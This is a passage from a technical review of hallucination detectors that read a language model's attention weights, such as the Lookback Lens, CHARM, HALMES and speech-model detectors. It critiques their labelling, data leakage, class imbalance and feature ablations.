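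RAGTruth's six models date from 2023, and two of them are closed. Anyone who wants to monitor a newer model can run RAGTruth's responses through it, as Ogasa and Arase did, or collect and label new responses. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (*LEMON*, 2026) needed labels for six models to build a detector that works on models it was not trained on. They used RAGTruth's human labels for three models. For the other three, they generated new responses and had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, mark the unsupported spans.

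### How far to trust the labels

Chuang and colleagues had three people check each of GPT-4o's verdicts on 70 summaries and 50 answers. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of the summaries (97%) and 47 of the answers (94%). This is good agreement, but the check was lenient. The checkers could see GPT-4o's verdict when they gave their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also gave a single yes or no for each response, so the check barely tested whether the marked spans begin and end in the right places. Finally, the sample of 70 summaries is small enough to be compatible with a true agreement rate of 90%.

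For the audit in the *LEMON* paper, Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked the 220 spans that Qwen2.5-32B had flagged in 90 responses from the three newly labelled models. They judged a clear majority of the flags to be correct. One summary said that an airline worker "had been working overtime", which was not in the article. Another called B.B. King a 15-time Grammy winner, when the article mentioned only 30 nominations.

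Most of the mistakes were false alarms, mainly in question answering and the business descriptions. For a recipe question, Qwen2.5-32B flagged cooking spray, cheese and slices of onion, all of which were in the source passage. It also flagged a restaurant's free Wi-Fi and outdoor seating, although the record listed both. Missed hallucinations were rare in the sample. The script that collected the flags caused a smaller problem. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes listed a span and then withdrew it in its explanation, but the script kept only the list. This may have affected 49 of the 2,967 flagged spans in the full test set, or 1.7%.

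| Task | Responses audited | Spans flagged | Responses with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 30 | 35 | 17 |
| Question answering | 30 | 76 | 2 |
| Business descriptions | 30 | 109 | 0 |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough to train on and that the errors have only a mild effect. One of their reasons is that a false alarm usually covers a whole clause, so its effect stays local. This conclusion seems a little optimistic, because they give examples of false alarms but do not count them, and 185 of the 220 flags are in the two tasks where false alarms were common.

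The labelling errors are also systematic. One would expect a model to attend heavily to the source when restating it faithfully, so labelling such text "hallucinated" teaches the classifier to put less weight on the heads that track the source, which are the ones it most needs. The same labels are then used for testing, so a detector that correctly accepts the cooking spray is scored as wrong. Anyone labelling data with a model should therefore check a sample from each task by hand, since checking 30 summaries would not have revealed the problem with recipes.

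### From marked spans to token labels

A labelling model returns flagged passages as text, so a script has to find them in the response. Bar-Shalom and colleagues search for an exact match and discard any passage without one. They then label a token as hallucinated if any of its characters falls inside a flagged span. This keeps the tokens at the edges of a span, but may include a few characters outside it. Tokenisers split words differently, so converting spans to token labels requires the tokeniser of the model whose attention the detector uses.

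Even a correct span label can include words that are not wrong. In one RAGTruth example, Llama-2-7B wrote that a restaurant was open Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00. The restaurant is closed on Mondays and shuts at 21:00 on most other days. The annotators marked the claim, so "Sunday" counts as hallucinated, although the restaurant is open on Sundays. The classifier gets the same label for every word in the span, whether or not that word makes the claim false.

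The next step is to pair each label with an attention row, where it is easy to make an off-by-one error. The model predicts a token from the attention row of the token before it, and the lookback ratio uses that row. A token's own row can also work, but training and live monitoring have to follow the same convention.

The features can be extracted after generation. Later tokens can't change an earlier attention row, so a single pass over the finished response recovers every row as it was during generation. Frasca and colleagues did this with the responses that Chuang and colleagues had published, and reproduced the original results. This method is safe only for signals computed from rows, since a column would include attention from later tokens.

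### Why one bad token makes a bad window

Chuang and colleagues prepared their training data in two ways. In the first, every example is a marked span that is either entirely sound or entirely hallucinated. Each hallucinated span is one example, and the sound examples are the text before the first hallucination, the text after the last one, and whole responses with no hallucination.

A live monitor has no marked spans, so the second way uses every possible window of eight consecutive tokens. A window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a hallucinated span by even one token. This rule is used because their system generates text in chunks of eight tokens and keeps or rejects each chunk as a unit. A chunk with seven sound tokens and one invented figure should be rejected, but labelling by majority would mark it as sound.

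This rule raises the proportion of positive examples. A hallucinated span of *s* tokens in the middle of a response overlaps *s* + 7 windows. For example, a 100-token response with one five-token hallucination in the middle has 93 windows, of which 12 are labelled hallucinated. That is 13% of the windows, compared with 5% of the tokens. The extra positives help a little with fitting, because hallucinations are otherwise scarce.

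The drawback is that the positive examples are mostly sound text. Those 12 windows contain 96 token positions, and only 40 of them are hallucinated. The hallucinated share is even smaller when a window contains a single bad token. Suppose a head's lookback ratio is 0.60 on sound tokens and 0.20 on the bad one. The average over the window is (7 × 0.60 + 0.20) / 8 = 0.55, so a drop of 0.40 becomes a drop of 0.05. The classifier has to distinguish that from ordinary variation, and its scores for such windows will be close to its scores for sound ones.

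The labels also stay bad after a hallucination has ended. If the monitor scores the latest eight tokens at every step, the label turns bad when the first hallucinated token enters the window and stays bad for seven steps after the last one is generated. A well-trained detector will therefore keep flagging for a while after the model has returned to the facts.

Labelling each token separately avoids the dilution but gives a noisier signal. Ogasa and Arase label tokens and handle the noise with a conditional random field as the last layer of their detector. This layer chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole text instead of deciding on each token alone. It learns that hallucinated tokens tend to come in runs, so it smooths out isolated flags. In its usual form it needs the finished text, because later tokens can change the best label for earlier ones.

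### The Lookback Lens classifier

The classifier that Chuang and colleagues trained is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each window, it takes the average lookback ratio of each of the 1,024 heads over the eight tokens. Logistic regression multiplies each average *r* by a coefficient *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*r*₁₀₂₄

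probability that the window is factual = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Chuang and colleagues labelled factual windows 1 and hallucinated windows 0, so their published classifier's output is high when the text is factual. The risk score is one minus this output. A monitor that flags high scores would flag the safest passages if it used the classifier's output directly.

An example with two heads and invented numbers shows how the coefficients work. The first head has a coefficient of +4, the second has −3, and *b* is zero. In a sound window, the first head's ratio is 0.7 and the second's is 0.3, so *z* = 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9. This gives a 0.87 probability of being factual and a risk score of 0.13. In a hallucinated window, the first head attends to the source less, with a ratio of 0.4, and the second attends to it more, with a ratio of 0.5. Now *z* = 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, and the risk score rises to 0.48.

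Fitting means finding the coefficients that make the labels in the training data most probable. With 1,024 coefficients and a few thousand responses, the classifier could learn chance patterns in the training set, so logistic regression normally includes a penalty on large coefficients. Chuang and colleagues left the penalty at the software's default. Frasca and colleagues tried twelve settings, which takes a few minutes of computing, and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This raised the same classifier's AUROC from 71.9% to 74.4% on news summaries and from 70.8% to 71.9% on question answering.

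Having too few hallucinated examples can harm a detector more than a poorly chosen penalty. Ogasa and Arase retrained the Lookback Lens on RAGTruth, where only about 3% to 5% of test tokens are hallucinated. Using eight-token windows and attention from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it detected 12.6% of the hallucinated tokens in question answering, 0.3% in business descriptions and none in summaries. They report that it had overfitted to the majority class and labelled nearly everything as not hallucinated.

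The poor result may be due to the cut-off rather than to how the classifier ranks windows. When 95% of the examples are factual, a classifier with weak evidence should give nearly every window a high probability of being factual. If it flags only windows below 50%, it will flag almost nothing, even if it ranks the hallucinated windows as the riskiest. Ogasa and Arase report precision, recall and F1 at a single cut-off, and those can't show whether the ranking failed as well. Standard remedies include giving hallucinated examples more weight during fitting and choosing the cut-off on validation data.

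### Results on the training task, and a leak

Chuang and colleagues compared lookback ratios with hidden states, using the same kind of classifier for both. They trained on one half of the data for a task, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged. The figures are AUROC:

| Features | Questions, marked spans | Summaries, marked spans | Questions, sliding windows | Summaries, sliding windows |
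|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 91.2% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 91.4% | 83.3% | 97.3% | 95.2% |

On marked spans, lookback ratios and hidden states perform similarly for questions, and lookback ratios do better for summaries. On sliding windows, hidden states do much better, with a best result of 97.4% from layer 24. Taken at face value, this would be a strong argument for using hidden states in a live monitor.

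Sliding windows are the harder test because they mix sound and hallucinated text. Lookback ratios lose about four points on them, as expected, but hidden states oddly gain between six and twelve. A likely explanation is that test data leaked into the training data. Frasca and colleagues point out that the original split could put passages from the same response in both the training and test sets. Two neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so a test window may be almost a copy of a training window. Hidden states carry a lot of information about which words are in the text, and a classifier with 4,096 of these numbers can recognise a passage from its training data. Lookback ratios record only where attention went, so a classifier using them is less able to memorise passages, and its scores here are more reliable.

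Two further results fit this explanation. Chuang and colleagues noted that the hidden-state classifiers tended to overfit, and these classifiers scored below the lookback ratios on a new task with sliding windows. The large gap also disappeared when Frasca and colleagues split the same data by whole response. Hidden states from layer 24 then scored 73.0% on questions and 71.3% on summaries, while lookback ratios with the default penalty scored 70.8% and 71.9%. Frasca and colleagues also scored single tokens instead of windows, so the leak may not account for the whole fall from 97%. Still, the sliding-window figures of 87.1% and 85.3% for the Lookback Lens are probably too high as well.

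Data should be split by response, and by source document if several responses share one. If the same news article appears in both training and test data, even in summaries by different models, a detector can score well by recognising the article instead of detecting hallucinations. Frasca and colleagues put 60% of the responses in the training set, 20% in a validation set for choosing settings and 20% in a test set. For RAGTruth, where six models responded to each source, Ogasa and Arase built their validation set from all six responses to each of 75 sources, 450 responses in total.

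### Which heads and layers carry the signal

To see whether all 1,024 heads are necessary, Chuang and colleagues retrained the classifier on subsets. They ranked heads by the absolute value of their coefficients in the full classifier, and also tried four-layer blocks of 128 heads each. The results are for marked spans, with training on one task and testing on the other, so they aren't comparable with the figures above.

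| Heads used | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 71.2% | 79.2% |
| Top 50 | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| Top 100 | 82.8% | 81.1% |
| Layers 1–4 | 69.6% | 64.0% |
| Layers 5–8 | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Layers 9–12 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Layers 13–16 | 81.2% | 78.2% |
| Layers 17–20 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Layers 21–24 | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Layers 25–28 | 66.0% | 74.4% |
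| Layers 29–32 | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| All 1,024 | 85.3% | 82.0% |

The signal is spread widely but unevenly. Fifty heads recover most of the accuracy, and the middle layers do clearly better than the rest. The layer results may be more useful for a live monitor, because the top 100 heads could be scattered across the whole network, while layers 13 to 16 are consecutive. Reading only those four layers would lower AUROC by about four points in either direction, and the software would have to expose attention weights in only an eighth of the layers.

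Heads that attend more to the source in accurate text get positive coefficients, and heads that attend more to the response get negative ones. The detector works better with both kinds than with either alone. On summaries, AUROC was 71.2% with the ten heads that had the largest coefficients, positive or negative, 65.1% with the ten most positive heads, and 59.5% with the ten most negative.

In one answer to a Natural Questions example, the model added the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". While it generated those words, lookback ratios were lower in the heads with the most positive coefficients, especially the strongest of them, and slightly higher in the heads with the most negative coefficients.

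Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads may matter because they keep the text consistent with itself. They may also matter because negative coefficients can cancel out the lookback ratio's upward drift in long responses, which would otherwise make later passages look increasingly safe. Nobody seems to have tested this second explanation, but a simple test would be to add position in the response as a feature and see whether the negative coefficients shrink.

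A single coefficient is an unreliable measure of a head's importance. When two heads behave alike, the fit can divide the weight between them in many ways, and a head whose ratio hardly varies can have a large coefficient but barely affect the score.

### CHARM: attention as a graph

The lookback ratio reduces each row of attention weights to one number per head and discards everything else, including which source tokens the model attended to and what those tokens had attended to in turn. Frasca and colleagues' detector, CHARM, keeps the individual weights and uses a neural network that learns how to summarise them.

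It treats the text as a graph. Every token is a node, and an edge connects each token to every earlier token it attends to. Each node's initial features are the token's attention to itself, one number per head. Each edge's features are the attention weights between its two tokens, also one per head, and a flag for whether the earlier token is in the prompt or the response.

The network then runs in steps called message passing. In each step, a node receives a message along every edge from the tokens it attends to. A small neural network computes each message from the sending node's numbers, the edge's weights and the mark. The node combines its incoming messages, and a second small network uses the result to update the node's numbers.

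The sales report example from the first section can illustrate one step. The source was "Sales rose 9%", the model had written "Revenue grew", and Head A's row for "grew" was 0.10, 0.15, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.20. The node for "grew" therefore starts with 0.20, its weight on itself, and has four incoming edges. Suppose the message network has learned to send four numbers along each edge. If the sender is a source token, the first number is a count of one and the third is the attention weight. If the sender is a generated token, the count goes in the second place and the weight in the fourth.

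| Message from | Source tokens | Generated tokens | Weight on source | Weight on generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 9% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Revenue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| After adding "grew" itself | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The update network adds the node's own count and weight, which gives the last line. The mean weight is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 per source token and 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 per generated token, so the lookback ratio for Head A is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 0.67. This counts the latest token as generated, as Chuang and colleagues do.

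Frasca and colleagues prove that this works for all heads at once. They give the message network's weights explicitly, since sorting numbers into places needs only additions and a simple cut-off at zero. Division is harder for a neural network, so for that step they rely on a general theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. The range is bounded only if the text's length is bounded, so the proof assumes a maximum length for the prompt and the response. A similar argument covers the self-attention score from *LLM-Check*.

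The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The version of CHARM that Frasca and colleagues ran also differs from the one in the proof. It averages the messages instead of adding them, and it sets every attention weight of 0.05 or less to zero, dropping an edge if no head gives it a weight above 0.05.

Averaging does little harm because it shrinks the counts and the weights by the same factor. Dividing the weights by the counts therefore still gives the mean weight per source token and per earlier generated token. Only the latest token's own weight no longer fits this calculation exactly.

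The cut-off matters more. In the example it would erase Head A's weight of 0.05 on "Revenue", although the edge would survive because Head B gives that token 0.30. With a long document, the cut-off can remove all of a head's attention to the source. If a head spreads 0.75 of its attention evenly over 1,000 source tokens, each gets only 0.00075, which is below the cut-off. CHARM as used in the experiments therefore can't reproduce the lookback ratio for heads that spread their attention broadly. This seems to have mattered little in practice. AUPR on question answering stayed between 40% and 41% for cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.1, while the cut-off of 0.05 reduced the average graph from about 198,000 edges to 15,000.

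A second step of message passing adds information that no row statistic contains. After the first step, the node for each generated token holds a summary of where its attention went, and in the second step later tokens receive those summaries. Suppose a model generates "$100m", which is not in the source, and then writes "(£64m)", attending mainly to that first figure. A single row shows only that the model attended to its own text, which is normal when converting a sum. Two steps can show that the tokens for "$100m" had attended little to the source. Frasca and colleagues tried one, two and three steps and chose between them using validation data.

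After the last step, a final network turns each node's numbers into a risk score for that token. To score a whole response, CHARM first averages the nodes' numbers. CHARM can compute token scores during generation because edges run only to earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change the scores.

CHARM's AUROC was one to three points above that of the Lookback Lens with a tuned penalty, but CHARM needs more care in training. The penalty of a logistic regression is one setting with a dozen values to try, while the search grid for CHARM has 576 combinations of learning rate, network size, number of steps and other settings. The summarisation data provides only about 600 responses for training, so it is worth fitting the logistic regression first, if only as a baseline for CHARM.

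## Detecting hallucinations about images and speech

The source that a response should match can also be an image or a recording. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, divides a picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a token. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, uses a 24 × 24 grid, so every picture becomes 576 tokens. Speech models similarly convert short stretches of sound into tokens. The image or sound tokens enter the language model as an unbroken block, and the same attention heads process them and the text.

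The separate block makes attention to the source easy to measure, because a monitor can add up a head's attention weights on the block without separating a document from the instructions around it. The errors are also easier to define. Most research on images studies object hallucination, in which the model names an object that is not in the picture. In speech, a hallucination is usually a fluent phrase that nobody said.

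Object hallucinations are easy to label because COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, lists the objects in each picture. A standard procedure called CHAIR finds the object nouns in a caption and checks them against the list. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for this instead, because CHAIR often missed objects or picked out extra words when a caption was ambiguous.

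### The five features of HALMES

Hu and colleagues designed HALMES to give a warning before the model names an invented object. It computes five features at each decoding step:

| Feature | How HALMES computes it | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Image attention | Total weight on the image, kept separate for each head | 1,152 |
| Prompt attention | Mean weight per prompt token, averaged over all heads | 1 |
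| Generated-text attention | Mean weight per earlier generated token, averaged over all heads | 1 |
| Text-to-image ratio | Generated-text attention divided by the average head's total weight on the image | 1 |
| Entropy | Entropy of each attention row divided by its maximum, averaged over all heads | 1 |

The first feature takes up 1,152 numbers because Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads. Together the five features give 1,156 numbers per token.

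The text-to-image ratio divides the average attention weight per generated token by the total weight on the image, so it falls as the output gets longer, even if the split between text and image stays the same. Suppose the average head places 0.30 of its weight on ten generated tokens and 0.20 on the image. The ratio is 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15. Once the model has written 30 tokens, the same split gives 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05.

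HALMES scores a window of tokens with a neural network that takes a fixed-size input, so it summarises each of the 1,156 numbers with five statistics: the mean over the window, the mean over the last five tokens, the standard deviation, the slope over time and the maximum. The network passes the resulting 5,780 inputs through a layer of 256 units and one more small block, then outputs the risk score. The first layer alone has about 1.5 million weights, compared with 1,025 in the Lookback Lens.

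### Labels from the tokens before each noun

To make training data, Hu and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 COCO images and used CHAIR to sort the object nouns into real and hallucinated. Each noun supplies one example, made from the tokens before it. Suppose the model writes "A dog sleeps on a sofa beside a lamp near a rug", and the picture contains everything except the lamp:

| Tokens in the example | Next noun | Label |
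|---|---|---|
| A | dog | Normal |
| A dog sleeps on a | sofa | Normal |
| A dog sleeps on a sofa beside a | lamp | Hallucinated |
| A dog sleeps on a sofa beside a lamp near a | rug | Discarded |

They discard real objects that come after the first hallucinated one, because the earlier mistake may already have disturbed the model's attention.

These labels suit a live monitor because the detector learns to recognise the attention patterns that precede an error. They also limit its accuracy. After "beside a", the model might have named a cushion that was in the image instead of the hallucinated lamp, and the same attention pattern would have been labelled normal.

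More seriously, the discarding rule makes position a clue to the label. In any caption with a hallucination, every normal example comes before every hallucinated one. Several features also change with position. The average attention weights per prompt token and per generated token both tend to fall as the text grows, because more tokens share the attention. Testing a detector that uses only position would show how much of HALMES's accuracy comes from position.

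The examples from one caption also overlap, because each starts at the beginning of the caption. Hu and colleagues describe a split that gives the training and validation sets the same proportion of each label, but they do not mention keeping each image's examples together. If examples from the same caption ended up in both sets, the reported accuracy would be too high, as it probably was for the Lookback Lens with sliding windows.

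### How well HALMES detects hallucinated objects

Besides Qwen3-VL-8B, Hu and colleagues tested HALMES on InternVL3.5-8B, where recall was slightly higher, at 87.2%. They also retrained the detector with one feature removed at a time:

| Features | Qwen3-VL-8B: AUROC | False positive rate | InternVL3.5-8B: AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 91.3% | 12.9% | 90.5% | 19.9% |
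| Without image attention | 78.9% | 35.6% | 81.7% | 37.5% |
| Without prompt attention | 88.7% | 15.1% | 88.1% | 22.3% |
| Without generated-text attention | 88.8% | 20.4% | 88.1% | 24.1% |
| Without text-to-image ratio | 87.9% | 18.2% | 88.2% | 21.1% |
| Without entropy | 87.9% | 16.0% | 88.1% | 22.0% |

Image attention matters most, which is unsurprising because removing it leaves only 20 of the 5,780 inputs. More surprisingly, the detector still reaches an AUROC of about 80% with those 20 inputs.

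Each of the other features appears to add two or three points, but this is probably an overestimate. The text-to-image ratio is calculated directly from two other features, so removing it should barely lower AUROC, yet AUROC fell about as much as when other features were removed. Some of the drop may come from chance differences between training runs. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the full and reduced detectors also seem to have been tested on different sets. The reduced detectors' recall and false positive rates all correspond to whole numbers of examples out of 225, while the full detector's correspond to whole numbers out of 147 but not 225.

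The signal is present in more than one part of the network. With image attention from only 12 of the 36 layers, AUROC stayed between 88% and 91% on both models. The middle third worked best on Qwen3-VL-8B and the last third on InternVL3.5-8B. A monitor restricted in this way would still have to read all 36 layers, because the other four features average over them.

The accuracy figures imply that the test sets held equal numbers of normal and hallucinated examples, but hallucinations are far less common in the captions that models write in practice. When Qwen3-VL-8B described COCO images with ordinary sampling, about 14% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image. At that rate, for every 1,000 objects mentioned, HALMES would correctly flag about 121 of the 140 hallucinated ones and wrongly flag about 111 of the 860 real ones, so roughly half of its warnings would be false alarms.

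Some newer models expose fewer attention rows. Qwen3.5-9B uses ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, which leaves 128 heads to read. HALMES still reached an AUROC of 88.2% on this model after retraining, with 82.4% recall and a false positive rate of 19.1%.

### Do models attend less to the image when they hallucinate?

The evidence is mixed on whether a monitor could detect object hallucinations just by tracking total attention to the image. This approach is based on the common explanation that a model hallucinates objects because it attends too little to the image and relies on which words usually go together.

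Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, found some support for the explanation. They had several models write long descriptions of COCO images, and the share of attention on the image fell steadily as the text grew. Hallucinated tokens clustered late in the descriptions and were much more common among the 30% of tokens with the least image attention.

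Length alone could produce both trends. The number of image tokens is fixed, so their share of attention tends to shrink as text tokens are added. With a 50-token prompt, a head that attended evenly to all tokens would place 91% of its weight on LLaVA's 576 image tokens after ten generated tokens, and 62% after 300. Later tokens would have lower image attention whether or not they were hallucinated. A fair test has to compare real and hallucinated objects at similar points in the text.

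Hu and colleagues found that attention to the image was higher before the model named real objects in the early layers, but higher before it named hallucinated ones in the middle and deep layers, although this gap narrowed towards the end of the network. They suggest that a late increase in image attention does not necessarily correct a description that has already gone wrong.

Before naming a hallucinated object, the model also attended less to its own earlier text, whereas it would be expected to attend more if it had shifted its attention there from the image. It also attended less to the prompt, and entropy was higher. However, the figures for the prompt and the generated text are averages per token, so these differences could be partly because hallucinated objects appear later.

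#### Equal attention to different content

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no systematic difference in the amount of image attention between real and hallucinated objects. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and measured attention as it wrote each object noun. Attention to the image peaked in layers 20 to 27, where the average was about the same for both. Because this average covers all heads, opposite differences in individual heads could have cancelled out.

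They then used the logit lens to examine the parts of the image that received the most attention. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which word it most resembles. When the model wrote "suitcase", the most-attended patches decoded to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it mentioned a cell phone that wasn't in the image, attention went to a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to a phone.

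Their detector takes the three image patches that receive the most attention and flags an object if those patches do not decode to a word similar to the object's name. It reached an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a method based on total image attention in layers 5 to 18. The detector requires hidden states as well as attention.

In a further experiment, the researchers masked the most-attended patches and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, such as a bowl that the model had apparently inferred from a round, ceramic-looking area. The rest remained while attention moved elsewhere, including a microwave in a kitchen without one, which they attribute to the model's learned associations with kitchens. Masking any part of an image can change the description, so only a comparison with randomly chosen patches would show how many objects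 would have disappeared anyway.

#### Scattered attention

Nguyen and colleagues propose that the spread of attention matters more than the amount. A real object should draw attention to one compact region, while attention for an invented object should scatter. For each layer, they average the heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most attention. They group neighbouring patches and drop very small groups, which may be attention sinks. If *m* is the total weight on the remaining groups and *H* is the entropy of attention outside the top patches, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then:

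dispersion = (1 − *m*) × *H*

If *m* is 0.6 and *H* is 0.7, the dispersion is 0.28. If *m* is 0.1 and *H* is 0.9, it is 0.81.

They tested this on captions for 4,000 COCO images, with 10% of the images held out. Dispersion alone gave an AUROC of 86% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 93% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 90% on InternVL-2.5-8B. Their best detector, which also measures how closely a token's hidden state resembles those of the image patches, reached 88% to 94%. Li and colleagues likewise found that hallucinated tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B had higher attention entropy, and that heads differed more in which parts of the image they attended to.

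Neither measure separates how evenly attention is spread over the image from how much attention the image gets. Li and colleagues apply the entropy formula to the raw weights on the image, which sum to less than one. If a total weight *v* falls evenly on 576 patches, the result is *v* × log(576/*v*), which is 0.87 when *v* is 0.1 and 2.27 when *v* is 0.3, even though the spread is the same. A higher entropy could therefore mean more attention to the image. Dispersion also uses raw weights, but it rises when the image gets less attention overall, because *m* falls. Rescaling the image weights to sum to one would fix both measures.

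#### Different heads change in different directions

In their work on Role-Break, Wang, Jin and colleagues offer the most convincing explanation for the conflicting results. They divide each head's attention into the shares going to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the text generated so far. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, hallucination was associated with a higher image share in some heads and a lower one in others. The overall association between image attention and hallucination also reversed between captions and yes/no questions.

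Their analysis handles the position problem better than the other studies do. They paired each hallucinated object with a real one at a nearby position in the same caption. The pattern of changes across heads was similar in separate halves of the data, and removing the normal trend over the length of a caption made little difference.

Averaging the heads hides much of this signal. On captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a classifier reached an AUROC of 82.7% when given the average shares for each layer and 92.6% when given the shares for each head. With separate heads, the image share alone averaged 93.2% on COCO captions across six models, compared with 94.6% for all four shares. Image attention is therefore very informative if the classifier can learn, for each head, whether more of it makes hallucination more or less likely.

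The researchers interpret the changes as departures from each head's normal role. They subtract the head's average share *μ* on faithful tokens from its current share *x* and divide by the standard deviation *σ*. This helps with interpretation but adds almost nothing to accuracy, for a simple mathematical reason. In logistic regression with coefficient *w* and constant *b*:

*w*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *b* = (*w*/*σ*)*x* + (*b* − *wμ*/*σ*)

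The right-hand side is an ordinary logistic regression on the raw share, with a different coefficient and constant, so only the penalty on large coefficients could make the results differ. On the LLaVA captions, AUROC was 92.6% with or without this step.

Their final detector is a logistic regression with about 3,000 coefficients for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its AUROC averaged 93.2% over six models and four benchmarks, with 97.0% on yes/no questions and 89.5% on captions. The yes/no tests were easier than they sound because the researchers fed the model both "Yes" and "No" for every question, so half the answers were wrong by design, including many the model would not have given. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects, the probability of the answer token alone reached 93.3% with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

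Nguyen and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of just 75% on the same model's own answers to POPE questions, only 217 of which were wrong. A detector based on total image attention scored 37%, worse than guessing, although it had reached 75% on captions. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few wrong answers, but it suggests that a rule based on total attention can fail badly on a different task.

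Wang, Jin and colleagues also sorted the hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions into three groups. One group had unusually high attention to the image, another had unusually high attention to the model's own text, and only the third had unusually low attention to the image. It is not known whether these shifts cause the errors, result from them or reflect an incomplete correction.

A monitor for image models should therefore keep the heads separate and learn from labelled examples which way each one changes. The Role-Break detector reads the attention row of the object word itself, so it can only flag an object after the model has written it. The HALMES results are a better guide for a monitor that has to act earlier.

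### Speech

When a speech model transcribes a recording correctly, some attention heads attend to steadily later parts of the audio as the text advances, which appears as a diagonal line on an attention map. Waldendorf and colleagues show a head in Voxtral-3B, a model that transcribes and translates speech, where the diagonal breaks down during a hallucination and attention returns to the start of the recording. The head still attends to the recording, but to the wrong part, so a monitor that measured only total attention to the recording could miss the hallucination.

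Their detector is a logistic regression on four features from each head:

- Audio ratio is the total weight on the recording, divided by that weight plus the total weight on generated text. The lookback ratio uses averages per token instead.
- Audio consistency is the correlation between a head's attention to the recording at one step and at the step before.
- Audio entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the recording, after rescaling the weights to sum to one.
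- Text entropy measures the same thing for the text prompt.

Audio consistency is designed to detect attention that has stopped moving. Suppose a recording has four tokens, and a head's weights on them change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 in the next step. The correlation between the two steps is −0.33. If the weights stay the same, the correlation is 1. High consistency does not always indicate a hallucination, because some heads attend to the start of the recording even when the transcript is correct.

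All four features are available during generation, although audio consistency needs two steps. The published results are for whole outputs.

#### Labelling transcripts

The researchers checked 1,950 English and German transcripts by hand and found 142 hallucinations. They used the results to set an automatic rule, which labels a transcript as hallucinated if its word error rate plus a score for differences in meaning exceeds 0.7. About 98% of the transcripts the rule labels as hallucinated really are, but it finds only 44% of all hallucinated transcripts.

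The training data were 40,000 recordings in four languages from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. The rule marked 1,178 of Voxtral-3B's transcripts as hallucinated. If it was as accurate here as on the hand-checked sample, it missed about 1,450 others. The same rule labels the test data, so the results mainly describe severe errors, and a detector is penalized for correctly flagging a subtler one that the rule missed.

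#### Results with fewer features

On VoxPopuli, the audio ratio alone detected Voxtral-3B's hallucinations with an AUPR of 67%, compared with 44% for a baseline that measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. The gain was smaller for Qwen-2-Audio, the other model tested, where all four features together reached 58% and the baseline 49%.

They also tested smaller sets of features on Voxtral-3B. The table gives AUPR on VoxPopuli and on CALLHOME, a set of noisy telephone conversations that they did not use for training:

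| Features | Number of inputs | VoxPopuli | CALLHOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty baseline | – | 44% | 59% |
| All four features, every head | 3,840 | 69% | 55% |
| Audio ratio, every head | 960 | 67% | 58% |
| Best 75 heads for each feature | 300 | 68% | 61% |
| Best 25 heads for each feature | 100 | 65% | 61% |
| Most stable inputs | 99 | 66% | 64% |

To find the most stable inputs, the researchers trained the classifier five times on different parts of the data, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. They kept the inputs with nonzero coefficients in at least four of the five runs, and most of these measured audio ratio or audio consistency. Each of the 99 inputs is one feature of one head, so the same head can appear more than once.

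The 99 inputs scored three points lower than the full set on VoxPopuli and nine points higher on CALLHOME. The researchers conclude that larger sets tend to overfit. On CALLHOME, the full set also did worse than the uncertainty baseline, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller set for recordings unlike the training data.

For speech translation, they trained separate detectors and treated the 5% of translations with the lowest automatic quality scores as hallucinations. AUPR was 44% on both models, compared with 25% for the best baseline on Qwen-2-Audio and 17% on Voxtral-3B. Recall remained low, as the detectors flagged fewer than 30% of these poor translations.

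## Using a detector on new tasks and new models

Most of the results so far come from detectors trained and tested on the same model and the same kind of task. In practice, an operator may use the model for a new task, replace it with a newer model, or do both. Replacing the model reduces a detector's accuracy much more than changing the task, because it changes the attention heads themselves, while a new task changes only what normal attention looks like in the same heads.

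### A new task

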